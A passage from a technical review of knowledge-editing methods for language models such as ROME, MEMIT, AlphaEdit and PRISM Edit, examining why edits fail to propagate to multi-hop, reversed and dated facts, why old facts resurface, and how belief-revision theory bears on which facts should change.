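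This matters for editing because ROME writes the new fact into one layer. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-J by writing the same edits into different layers. One of their examples is "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" Making the Eiffel Tower the tallest building changes the first hop, so the right answer becomes France. Moving the Burj Khalifa to Spain changes the second hop, so the right answer becomes Spain.

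They prompted the model to answer 240 MQuAKE questions with an edited first hop and 359 with an edited second hop directly. The last column below comes from a separate test on 100 edits and gives the share of questions about similar subjects on which the model still prefers the true answer to the edit's new object. All figures are percentages.

| Layers edited | Two-hop accuracy, first hop edited | Two-hop accuracy, second hop edited | Average | Similar subjects unaffected |
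|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 |

The single-layer results fit the theory. First-hop edits work best in early layers and second-hop edits in late ones, so no single layer suits both. Because He and colleagues moved the edit between layers themselves, this is also evidence from intervention. But even the best layer for second-hop edits reaches only 10 percent, so layer depth can't be the whole problem.

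They identified two other failures, one of which is that edits in late layers generalize poorly to new wordings. For first-hop edits, accuracy on a reworded question about the edited fact itself fell from 92.5 percent for edits at layer 5 to 31.7 percent at layer 20. This is probably because the subject's key depends more on the surrounding words in later layers. The average similarity between the keys for the original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25, where 1 means the keys point in the same direction.

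The other failure is overfitting to the edited fact. When asked for the country, the model may give the intermediate answer, "Eiffel Tower", instead. To measure this, He and colleagues removed the intermediate answer from the model's output and counted how often the right final answer took its place. In the unedited model, the intermediate answer had blocked 3 percent of the answers that were correct after its removal, compared with 30 percent after an edit at layer 5.

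Their remedy, *redundant editing*, writes the same fact into several layers so a copy is available at whatever depth the question needs it. They run ROME on each layer separately, then load all the changed matrices into one model. With six layers edited, average two-hop accuracy rose from 16.1 to 31.6 percent.

The edited model now preferred the new object for 83 percent of the questions about similar subjects. Its fluency score, which falls when text becomes repetitive, dropped from 621 to 290, and overfitting rose to 56 percent. He et al. describe this as trading off "some specificity and language naturalness", which understates how severe the side effects were.

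The gain is also doubtful evidence of better reasoning. All of it came from second-hop edits, while accuracy on first-hop edits fell from 28.3 to 23.3 percent. When an edit changes the second hop, the edit's new object is the right answer to the two-hop question, so a model that answers "Spain" to any question about location will get the Burj Khalifa question right without connecting the two facts. He and colleagues attribute the gain to better generalization and more possible chains between facts, but the loss of specificity suggests that simply repeating the new object accounts for at least part of it.

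Other experiments support a role for depth but show that it does not explain every failure. *ACE* (2025) removed the deep-layer part of a multi-hop edit and found that the intermediate steps stayed intact while activation at the final answer dropped by over 40 percent. *CaKE* (2025) found failure patterns in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 that hopping too late does not explain. It has a separate category for cases in which a model knows both facts but fails to combine them, regardless of which first hop leads to the bridge entity.

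Written reasoning largely avoids the depth problem, because the model processes each new token from the first layer, with the intermediate answer already in the text. In Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, GPT-J with ROME edits answered 8.7 percent of MQuAKE questions correctly when the examples in the prompt gave only answers. When the examples also spelled out the steps, accuracy rose to 27.5 percent, though most answers were still wrong.

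### The old fact survives

Many of those wrong answers were the ones the model gave before the edit. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the original fact remains in the model after an edit and resurfaces when a question depends on it. For example, after an edit changes the president from Obama to Biden, the model may name Biden when asked who the president is but still name Michelle Obama as the president's wife.

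They measured what remains with a *Retain Score*:

$$\text{RS} = \frac{D_o - \mu}{\sigma}$$

*D*ₒ is the raw score that the model gives the old object as the next token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all tokens. A Retain Score of 10 means that the old object's raw score is ten standard deviations above the mean. In unedited GPT-J, many Retain Scores were between 10 and 15. ROME generally lowered them, but many were still between 5 and 10. When the edits for a question had a higher total Retain Score, the model gave the old multi-hop answer more often and the correct new one less often.

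That is a correlation, and facts that resist editing might also be hard to reason from for some other reason. Zhang and colleagues therefore built KELE, a version of ROME that also lowers the old object's score. While searching for the new value, KELE adds a penalty of max(0, *D*ₒ − *D*ₖ), where *D*ₒ is the old object's score and *D*ₖ is the *k*th-highest score among all tokens. The penalty applies only while the old object ranks above position *k*, which limits the damage from erasing it.

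On GPT-J, KELE raised the average share of correct multi-hop answers from 14.6 to 24.0 percent and lowered the share of old answers from 18.4 to 13.0 percent. On the smaller GPT-2 XL, correct answers rose only from 10.3 to 12.0 percent. The comparison with ROME is flawed because KELE edited GPT-J at layer 12, while ROME ran with its published settings. Those settings use layer 6 for GPT-J, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Changing the layer alone affects multi-hop accuracy, as He and colleagues later found.

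Zhang and colleagues also varied the strength of the erasure, which is a fairer test. Stronger erasure kept reducing the number of old answers, but the number of correct answers peaked at *k* = 1 and then leveled off or declined. Removing the old fact can stop the model from answering "Michelle Obama", but it does not make the model answer "Jill Biden".

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the old fact survives. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, they trained a single mask on 3,000 edits, then applied it to edits of other facts. The mask is a fixed set of positions in the edited matrix to set to zero. Across GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, the masks removed between 4.5 and 15 percent of the weights in the edited layer.

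On unseen edits, the masked models preferred the old object to the new one in 68 to 82 percent of cases, up from 7 percent or less before masking. The mask contains no information about those facts, so the old answers must have come from the weights that remained. Applying the mask during editing reduced the success rate from 98 to 38 percent. The shared positions are therefore important for both making an edit and keeping it.

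One explanation is that the layer changed by ROME or MEMIT produces an unusually strong signal, later attention layers concentrate on it, and the original information never reaches the answer. On GPT-2 XL, the average probability was 0.045 for original facts in the unedited model and 0.87 for new facts in the ROME-edited model. *STEAM* (2025) similarly found that the probability of an ordinary fact rises gradually across layers, while that of an edited fact jumps sharply from the middle layers onward.

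Holmov and colleagues argue that this explains why edits fail to propagate. The inference is reasonable, but they measured only the edited facts and general language ability, not whether connected facts change. KELE has flaws but comes closer to testing the explanation.

Several other results also indicate that the old fact remains after an edit. He and colleagues found the original answer among the ten most likely next tokens after 46 percent of their edits. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) found that ROME-edited models usually began with a different first token from the unedited model, but when given the unedited model's first token, they mostly continued as that model would have.

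An edited model can return to the old answer when the prompt mentions it. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited Llama 3 8B to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president. The model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but returned to Biden when the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

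In one version of their test, the researchers put a Wikipedia summary of the old object before the question. Models edited with AlphaEdit then gave the old answer 73 percent of the time, and those edited with ROME 55 percent. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers built the test set from cases that had already shown the behavior. By copying hidden states from the failing prompt into the successful one, they found that certain attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) in later layers bring the old answer back. A long conversation about Messi would naturally mention Miami, so the old answer could easily return in ordinary use.

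### A fact and its reverse

People who learn that Messi plays for Inter Milan can also name him as one of the club's players. In the models that Meng and colleagues studied, the two directions of a fact are separate. The researchers say that changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" requires two edits.

In the key-value formula, an edit to Messi's club changes what the layer returns for Messi's key. A question that begins with Inter Milan produces the club's key, and the layer returns nearly the same value for that key as before. Changing the Inter Milan entry would require another edit to the matrix, with its own key and target value.

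Meng and colleagues state this as a limitation of ROME but did not test it separately. A 2022 investigation by Thibodeau, cited by He and colleagues, found that ROME edits often fail in the reverse direction and with synonyms. But ROME got almost half of the reversed questions right in Yao and colleagues' tests, so the two directions can't be completely separate, unless lenient marking produced much of that score.

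Reversed questions are also hard to interpret when they have more than one correct answer. A club has many players, so a model asked to name one from Inter Milan can correctly name someone other than the player in the edit. The test is fair only for relations with one answer in each direction, such as a country and its capital.

### Facts that share parameters

The causes so far concern facts that an edit should change but doesn't. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for something that would predict which facts change and which do not. They compared the facts' gradients, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make each answer more likely. Their measure is

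$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the fact to be edited and *y* is a related fact. Each has a question *q* and an answer *a*, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

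Simple calculus gives a reason to expect this to matter. If training moves the parameters a small step of size η along the gradient of *x*, the probability of *y*'s answer changes by about

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x) \cdot \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)$$

So facts with similar gradients move together, and facts with perpendicular gradients hardly affect each other. The expression does not depend on whether one fact implies the other. But ROME and MEMIT compute their changes differently, so whether the same pattern holds for them has to be tested.

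Qin and colleagues tested GradSim with both methods on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, using questions from RippleEdits. They compared it with how often the edited model gave the right new answer and with how much more likely that answer became. The correlation was positive and reached 0.85. However, the points fell into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues think correspond to successful and failed edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either one.

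In one failure case, models edited to make Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The plain and negated statements had very similar gradients, and their probabilities rose almost in proportion. The edit spread to this contradiction better than edits spread to most facts that actually follow from them.

Models also answered "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. The gradient for "Syria" was much closer to that of the edited fact than the gradient for "Arabic" was. When the researchers edited a fact in English or Chinese in Baichuan, a bilingual model from 2023, the change rarely carried over to the other language. The gradients for the English and Chinese versions were almost perpendicular, even though both stated the same fact.

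The abstract associates these failures with very low gradient similarity. That fits the failures between the two languages but not the negation failures, where similarity was too high. It would be more accurate to say that gradient similarity is often too low or too high to match the logical relation between facts.

Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and preservation or relation specificity, which measure how well models kept the facts that should stay the same. This is odd if shared parameters are the main way that changes spread. Qin and colleagues also say that the correlations they did find do not establish a cause. Testing for one would require changing how similar two facts' gradients are and then checking whether the same edit spreads differently.

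### Side effects of the same machinery

An edit to shared parameters can also change unrelated facts. Wang and colleagues found that edits tend to affect facts with similar embeddings (the vectors by which the model represents them), even when no chain of facts connects them to the edit. They report that the best existing method they tested severely affected 16.5 percent of unrelated facts.

Standard locality tests miss much of this disturbance. Liu and colleagues added small amounts of random noise to the embeddings of the edit prompts, which creates inputs close to the edited fact that match no actual sentence. They then compared the model's final hidden state on these inputs before and after editing, with a score of 100 for no change. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit made 99.6 percent of the edits successfully and scored 70 on the usual test of neighboring facts, not far below the unedited model's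 79. On the noisy inputs, AlphaEdit scored only 68, MEMIT 65 and ROME 54. These scores are not error rates, because a different hidden state doesn't always lead to a different answer.

Ren and colleagues offer a theory of why small edits can disturb so much. A layer's outputs for *n* different inputs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The singular value decomposition of these outputs finds the directions and gives each a number σₖ that describes how much the outputs vary along it. The typical size of the signal in direction *k* is σₖ/√*n*.

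If an edit shifts the output by *c*ₖ in that direction, its relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

A shift of 0.1 hardly matters where the signal is typically about 10, since *R*ₖ is 0.01, but it overwhelms a signal that is typically 0.01, since *R*ₖ is then 10. Ren and colleagues argue that such distortions pass through the later layers and damage unrelated knowledge and reasoning.

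The theory assumes that some directions carry almost no signal (*dimensional collapse*), that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay roughly fixed over a short series of edits. Under these assumptions, if every edit pushes the same way, the distortion in a low-signal direction grows in proportion to the number of edits.

The measurements support these assumptions only in part. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest σ was about 100 million times the smallest. But ratios of this size are near the limits of single-precision arithmetic, so rounding error may account for some of the smallest values. In the sampled layers from 5 to 25, the effective number of dimensions was 75 to 80 percent of the total, a rather mild collapse. It fell to 50 percent in layer 30 and 25 percent in layer 31. The weak directions also drifted quickly as edits accumulated,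 which breaks the third assumption. Ren and colleagues expect this drift to make the damage worse than the formula predicts.

They then compared the median *R*ₖ with the edited model's scores at successive points in a long series of edits. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. If larger distortions go with worse performance, these correlations should be strongly negative.

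| Measure | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | −0.86 | −0.96 | −0.77 | −0.20 |
| Generalization | −0.86 | −0.42 | −0.08 | 0.64 |
| Locality | −0.91 | −0.73 | −0.49 | 0.03 |
| Portability | −0.86 | −0.81 | −0.66 | 0.35 |

ROME fits the theory on all four measures, and MEMIT fits it on three. For WISE, a method that adds parameters, only the correlation with reliability is statistically significant. AlphaEdit shows no significant correlation, and two of its values are clearly positive.

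Even the strong correlations are weak evidence of a cause. The published significance levels imply only about nine measurements per method. Distortion and damage also both tend to grow with the number of edits, so almost anything else that grows with it would correlate with falling scores. A better test would reduce *R*ₖ while keeping the number of edits the same. Ren and colleagues seem right to call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis, and the AlphaEdit results are already evidence against a general version of it.

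The theory also explains damage to other facts better than it explains missing consequences. It can explain why an edited model forgets where Messi was born, but not why the model fails to update his league to Serie A.

### Reasoning models return to the old fact

The models in most of these experiments answer immediately. Newer reasoning models first write a long chain of thought, which should help them combine facts because they do not have to make every hop in one pass. But ROME optimizes the first few tokens after a short prompt, and a reasoning model may write hundreds more before it answers. *CRANE* (2026), a study of models that reason about images and text, makes the more general point that existing editing methods were designed for models that answer directly.

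Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model from 2025. Some edits changed the next token, but the model then returned to the outdated fact in its written reasoning. In other cases, it invented a plausible explanation to make its reasoning coherent, or lost track of the question. The researchers describe these failures from individual cases and do not establish how often each occurs or what causes it.

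Xie and colleagues' results suggest one possible cause. If a short question about Joe Biden can make an edited model name the old president again, a reasoning model might also return to the old fact after mentioning Messi's years in Miami while working toward an answer. None of these studies tested this directly. A fairly easy test would be to delete each mention of the old club from the reasoning and let the model continue.

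The overall scores were low. After single edits with ROME, the reasoning model gave the new answer to 36 percent of the direct questions, up from 3 percent before editing, and got 18 percent of the portability questions right, up from 4 percent. AlphaEdit scored 43 percent on the direct questions but only 9 percent on the portability questions.

Repeated ROME edits also damaged the model's general reasoning. Its average accuracy on reasoning tests, mainly in mathematics, fell by less than three points after ten edits but was close to zero after 100. AlphaEdit left this accuracy almost unchanged even after 100 edits, so it can preserve general reasoning even when it fails to make the model reason from the new fact.

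## Deciding which connected facts should change

Before measuring how an edit propagates, a researcher has to decide which answers it should change. A single triple often does not determine this. For example, if an edit gives Prince an invented sibling, the two may or may not have the same mother.

### One triple, two birthplaces

*EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a model might work out where Messi was born after an edit makes him a Dutch citizen. The model could keep its belief that he was born in Argentina and conclude that he changed citizenship later. Or it could keep a belief that Dutch citizens are born in the Netherlands and conclude that he was born there. That second belief is not true of every Dutch citizen, but it gives a reasonable guess about a person's birthplace when citizenship is the only information available.

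In real life, different events could explain the same edited triple, such as one that makes Messi a citizen of the Netherlands. If he moved there in 2024 and obtained citizenship, he was still born in Argentina, was still an Argentine citizen in 2023 and still won the World Cup in 2022. If it turned out that he had been born and raised in the Netherlands, his birthplace and much of his childhood would have to change.

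Liu and colleagues use the term *deduction anchor* for the old beliefs that stay fixed while someone works out an edit's consequences. If an edit moves Messi to Inter Milan, the anchor includes the belief that Inter Milan plays in Serie A. Without that belief, one cannot infer his new league from his new club.

### The formal account

Liu and colleagues treat knowledge as a set *K* of propositions. A language model counts as knowing a proposition if it gives the matching completion, such as "Argentina" after "Messi was born in", a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is below 0.5. The *deductive closure* of a set, written Cl, is everything that follows logically from it. If *K* contains "Tom was born in New York" and "New York is in the United States", its closure also contains "Tom was born in the United States". Since no one can write down all the rules of everyday deduction, Liu and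 colleagues use a capable language model to judge what follows from statements in its prompt.

Let *E* be the edit and *H* the anchor, a subset of *K*. The *editing boundary* is Cl(*H* ∪ *E*), everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. It is wider than the edit scope because it also contains the anchor's own unchanged beliefs. Editing then takes two steps:

$$D = \{p \in K : \neg p \in \text{Cl}(H \cup E)\}, \qquad K' = \text{Cl}\big((K \setminus D) \cup E\big)$$

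The first step collects in *D* every old belief that the boundary contradicts. The second deletes those beliefs, adds the edit and draws all the conclusions, which gives the new knowledge *K*′. For this to work, the anchor has to meet a consistency condition:

$$\text{for every } k \in \text{Cl}(K \setminus D), \quad \neg k \notin \text{Cl}(H \cup E)$$

This condition means that the surviving beliefs may not imply anything that contradicts the boundary. It matters because in classical logic a contradiction implies every proposition. An inconsistent *K*′ would imply that Messi plays for every club in the world, which Liu and colleagues call *knowledge explosion*.

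They prove that two simple choices of anchor fail. One example is a model with three beliefs: Paris is in France, Osaka is in Japan, and places in France are far from places in Japan. The edit "Paris is near Osaka" is incompatible with the three beliefs together but does not refute any one of them alone.

When the anchor is empty, the first step deletes only what the edit refutes by itself. All three beliefs therefore survive and clash with the edit, a result called the *no-anchor fallacy*.

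The other simple choice, called the *max-anchor fallacy*, is to hold fixed every old belief that the edit does not refute by itself. All three beliefs then belong to the anchor. But if Paris is in France and near Osaka, Osaka can't be in Japan, so the anchor contradicts the edit.

According to the proofs appended to Liu and colleagues' preprint, any breach of the consistency condition leads to explosion. This is a slip, because under the preprint's own definitions, the largest anchor fails in a different way. A contradictory boundary implies the negation of every old belief, so the first step deletes all of them and leaves the model with only the edit and what follows from it.

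A workable anchor must either keep Paris in France and move Osaka, keep Osaka in Japan and move Paris, or drop the belief about distance. Liu and colleagues prove that a workable anchor always exists for edits of this kind. Their proof goes through a list of the old beliefs and keeps each one that is compatible with the edit and with those already kept. The result depends on the order of the list, since whichever city comes first keeps its country. Logic alone can rule out contradictory sets of answers, but it doesn't determine which consistent set to use.

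Liu and colleagues attribute the largest anchor to Cohen and colleagues, which seems unfair because the handwritten rules in RippleEdits do specify, for each relation, which facts to recompute and which to keep. A better criticism is that nobody defended those choices.

### Does an ambiguous edit make a model less certain?

Liu and colleagues expected such contradictions to make models less certain. Two incompatible answers to one question can't both have a probability above one half, so they predicted that both would fall below the threshold for knowledge. They tested this on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, with ten cities including Paris, Osaka and Lagos. They told each model that one city was near another in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The model's most likely answer had a lower probability than when they asked the question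 on its own. The drop appeared to be larger in models that reason better.

Knowledge explosion is a poor explanation for this. The theorem applies to a deductively closed set of beliefs, and language models' beliefs are far from closed. A model that misses most consequences of its beliefs won't come to believe everything because two of them contradict each other. Unedited GPT-J, for example, failed more than half of the MQuAKE questions. Even according to the preprint, closure "may be only approximately true" of current models.

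Lower certainty may also be the right response. Suppose a careful person is 99 percent sure that Paris is in France and, independently, 99 percent sure that Osaka is in Japan. They then learn for certain that the two cities are near each other. Both beliefs can't be true, which leaves three cases: only the one about Paris is true (probability 0.0099), only the one about Osaka is true (0.0099), or neither is (0.0001). If the news is equally likely in all three cases, the probability that Paris is in France becomes

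$$\frac{0.0099}{0.0099 + 0.0099 + 0.0001} \approx 0.50$$

So an ideal reasoner's certainty would fall from 99 to about 50 percent. This would also explain why certainty fell more for better reasoners, since they should notice more of the conflict. Most people would reject the news, but a model cannot reject an edit.

The experiment also lacks a useful control. It compared the edited prompt with a bare question, so some of the fall in certainty could come from adding any sentence about another city. Testing a true sentence, such as one placing Paris near Versailles, would have helped separate that effect from the effect of the edit. Because the edit was in the prompt, the result does not show how a weight edit affects certainty.

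A second test replaced the bare fact in the prompt with a short description of an event that would make it true. Llama 2 7B Chat answered related questions with more certainty in 79.6 percent of cases and with less in 7.6 percent. Some of this increase is unsurprising, because the questions came from the event descriptions, which often contain the answers. But the descriptions still increased certainty when the questions came from the triples alone. More certain answers aren't necessarily more accurate, and a vague description can leave as much open as a triple. Still, the result fits the idea that an event helps the model identify which facts to hold fixed.

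### Belief revision

Philosophers study the same choice as the problem of *belief revision*. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that researchers who edit models have taken on this problem without drawing on the literature about it. The classical theory, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a logically closed set of sentences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006), much as Liu and colleagues do. Its central idea is minimal change, which means accepting the new information and altering as little else as possible.

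Minimal change does not settle the Paris and Osaka case, because moving either city is an equally small change. The usual rule in AGM is to give up the beliefs with the least explanatory and informational value, but Hase and colleagues note that philosophers have proposed many standards for judging this and agreed on none. AGM also requires the reasoner to always accept new information, which the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes as a common criticism. This requirement is suitable when a developer is correcting a model, but not when a chatbot's users may be lying to it.

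Several of the twelve open problems that Hase and colleagues list concern which facts should change. Some edits are compatible with many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Negative edits are often ambiguous in the same way. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the edit doesn't specify a new address. An extreme edit might require a model to believe that the moon is made of cheese, which leaves unclear what the Apollo astronauts brought back. No one can write a sensible answer key for that edit, although it would be a good test of whether a method can change a deeply held belief.

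The right conclusion to draw from an edit also depends on what the model already believed. Two models can rationally draw different conclusions from the same edit, so grading both against one answer key may be unfair to one of them. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked a model's background beliefs before judging its answers. Edits also usually come without a source or evidence, which people rely on when deciding how much to revise their beliefs.

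Many connections between facts are only probable. If biologists find that a new species is a vertebrate, the chance that it is venomous changes, but experts may disagree about how much. Averaging their estimates does not help if the experts fall into two camps, because the average may be a number that none of them believes.

A more basic objection is that language models may not have beliefs that ought to be coherent. They learn from text by many authors who contradict one another, and a model may imitate different authors in different contexts. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that a model assigns probabilities to words, and these do not measure how strongly it believes a proposition. This is also a problem for Liu and colleagues' measure of certainty. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that is 80 percent sure which Beyoncé album is the latest. It could give the title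 a probability of 0.8, or give a probability of 1 to a sentence containing the title and the words "I am 80% sure."

This objection applies more strongly to describing models as rational than to testing them for consistency. Someone who asks an edited model about Messi's club and then about his league needs consistent answers, whether or not the model believes either of them.

### An edited model against a Bayesian reasoner

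Hase and colleagues also built an artificial world in which the right response to every edit has an exact value. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about them in a simple formal language. Some properties made others more likely, so that a person's place of education, for example, affected the odds of each occupation. They trained a small transformer with 83 million parameters on this corpus until it had memorized over 90 percent of the 100,000 facts.

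The standard of comparison was a Bayesian model fitted to the same corpus. It starts with equal odds for every possible answer and updates them by counting sentences. An edit counts as many new observations, either 1,000 or just enough to raise the new fact's probability to 0.95. The consequences for occupation then follow from

$$p(\text{job} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school} \mid \text{person})$$

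Suppose an edit gives a person a 0.95 probability of having attended a certain university. If 60 percent of its graduates are politicians, compared with 10 percent of graduates from elsewhere, the probability that this person is a politician should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.575.

After being fine-tuned with a rank-one change to its MLP matrices, the transformer gave the new answer to the edited question every time. But where the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a connected question, the edited model gave the right answer in only 1 percent of cases. Before the edit, it had agreed with the Bayesian model on 97 percent of the same questions. In one example, changing Grace Stone Coates's university should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not. The edited model did not even accept the edited sentence when it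 ended in "is true."

This result comes from a tiny model that never learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. The Bayesian standard also holds fixed the statistics linking schools to occupations and lets the individual's occupation change. That is correct in the experiment's constructed world, where the odds of each occupation depend only on the school. But in ordinary life, someone who had often read that Coates was a producer would go on believing it after learning that she attended a different university.

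Later work has tested whether models follow Bayes' rule when evidence appears in the prompt. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to following it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models still generally violate the rule, though it concludes that current models with suitable tools could already make complex updates. These findings are compatible, and they suggest that a strong model could help decide what an edit implies, but its answers would need checking.

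### Old facts that stay true of the past

Many apparent conflicts disappear once facts have dates. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as US president in January 2025, but Biden is still the right answer for 2023. If Messi moves to Milan, the edit should preserve the fact that he used to play for Inter Miami. But if an edit corrects a fact that was never true, the answers about the past must change too. An undated triple does not show whether an edit corrects an error or records a change.

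Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-granularity Temporal Knowledge Editing over Large Language Models*, therefore give each fact a start and an end date, precise to the year, month or day. They edited GPT-J and kept only the 829 of 13,220 test cases in which the model already knew the old fact but not the new one. Versions of MEND, ROME and MEMIT adapted for dated facts got 80 to 92 percent of current answers right but only 19 to 30 percent of past ones. Their own method, SPIKE, got 76 to 84 percent of current answers and 81 to 85 percent of past ones right. SPIKE keeps its changes in a table and applies them only when a question matches the subject, relation and date. Otherwise, the original model answers, which preserves much of the old knowledge.

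Weight edits have a specific difficulty with dates. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, found that in Llama 3 8B, from 2024, the subject's representation in the layers that editors usually change is almost the same whatever the date in the prompt. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the subject's keys for two dates and an edit adds Δ*W* to the matrix, then

$$\|\Delta W k_1 - \Delta W k_2\| \le \|\Delta W\| \, \|k_1 - k_2\|$$

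When the keys are nearly equal, the edit adds nearly the same thing for both dates. Huang, Zheng and colleagues call this a geometric limit that no optimizer can overcome. That claim is too strong for prompts that begin with the date. They report a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 between the keys, but two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.97 still differ by about a quarter of their length. The limit is exact when the date comes after the subject, because these models process text from left to right, so later words can't affect the subject's key.

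PRISM Edit avoids the problem by searching for one value that works with three prompts: one dated after the change, one dated before it, and one with no date, which should get the current answer. Later layers then use the date to select the answer. Cutting the early attention routes that carry the date reduced the share of cases with both answers right from 74 to 23 percent, which is good evidence that the method works as described.

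The table shows results on Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits in batches of 100. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Past answer right, unedited | Past answer right, PRISM Edit | Both right, AlphaEdit | Both right, PRISM Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older false edits with dates added | 48.7 | 95.5 | 46.8 | 82.4 |
| Real changes | 15.7 | 60.8 | 19.4 | 37.4 |
| Real past facts with invented successors | 15.7 | 60.2 | 6.5 | 22.8 |

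PRISM Edit is clearly better than AlphaEdit, but it gets both answers right for little more than a third of the real changes. The first two columns also show that it adds old facts as well as preserving them, since the unedited model did not know most of the old facts in the last two sets. AlphaEdit received the old facts too, as separate edits, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Neither score measures whether a model can keep an old fact that nobody supplied, or work out which connected facts also belong to the past.

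A third approach is to teach the model why the old fact gave way to the new one. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 reached 85.3 percent accuracy with this method on MQuAKE's multi-hop questions about real changes. The approach fits the case for anchors, since knowing the cause of a change helps identify what else should change. But these changes are old enough that newer models have often learned them in training. Unedited Qwen2.5 7B answered 60.8 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, so the score is weak evidence for the method.

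### Are hand-set answers good enough?

Most researchers still decide in advance, for practical reasons, which facts should change and which should stay. The failures are too large for disputed cases to explain. In the RippleEdits comparison by Huang, Liu and colleagues, weight edits spoiled 65 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same. Even if one label in five were wrong and every wrong label counted as a failure, 45 of those 65 percentage points would remain. Direct edits, which can be judged without deciding which connected facts should change, often fail too. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a success rate of 38.5 percent under realistic conditions, compared with the 96.8 percent that earlier work had reported.

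Another reply, which Hase and colleagues themselves suggest, is to use edits based on facts that became true after a model's training ended, because the model should not already know them. However, newer models soon learn these facts. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with CRAFT, a dataset of real changes that is meant to keep growing. It includes a test of whether edits handle time correctly.

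*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses invented events set between 2030 and 2035, such as elections, typhoons and a World Cup. These events can't contradict what has already happened, and no model has seen them in training. People checked all the generated entities for consistency and had to correct about 35 percent of them.

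Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on false edits that contradict very common facts, and it answered only 17.86 percent of questions about related facts correctly. They blame the contradictions. For example, they think that moving the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania makes it inconsistent or impossible to predict the winner of the 2028 European football championship. But even this example, chosen to show a clear conflict, has more than one reasonable answer. England might still take part, since Israel plays in European football competitions although it is in Asia.

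Answers set by hand can also be wrong even when the question is not deeply ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues' main example gives Biden as president on January 20, 2025, a day when Biden and Trump each held office for part of the day. Under the paper's own definition, a fact stops holding on its end date and the next one begins, so the answer should be Trump.

The practical defense is convincing for aliases, strict rules and dated real events, and for showing that a method fails badly. It is much weaker for ranking methods that differ by a few points on false edits, where the answer key may reflect its author's choice of which facts to hold fixed. A fairer test of such edits would accept any consistent set of answers. A model edited to make Messi Dutch could pass by keeping his birth in Rosario and having him naturalized, or by moving his birth and childhood to the Netherlands. It would fail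 if it gave him a Dutch birth certificate but left the rest of his early life in Argentina unexplained.

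## Editing an event that changes several entities at once

An *event edit* gives the model a description of an event instead of a triple. For example, a description of how Messi became a Dutch citizen helps show which old facts should stay the same, such as his birthplace, while a triple leaves this unclear. Event edits are also closer to how facts change in the world, where one transfer or election can change facts about several people and organizations on the same day.

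In triple editing, someone has to work out which triples a piece of news affects and then edit each of them. Peng and colleagues, who defined event editing as a task, leave that work to the model. It receives one description and then has to answer questions about every participant. For an event *e*, they write the goal, in slightly different symbols, as

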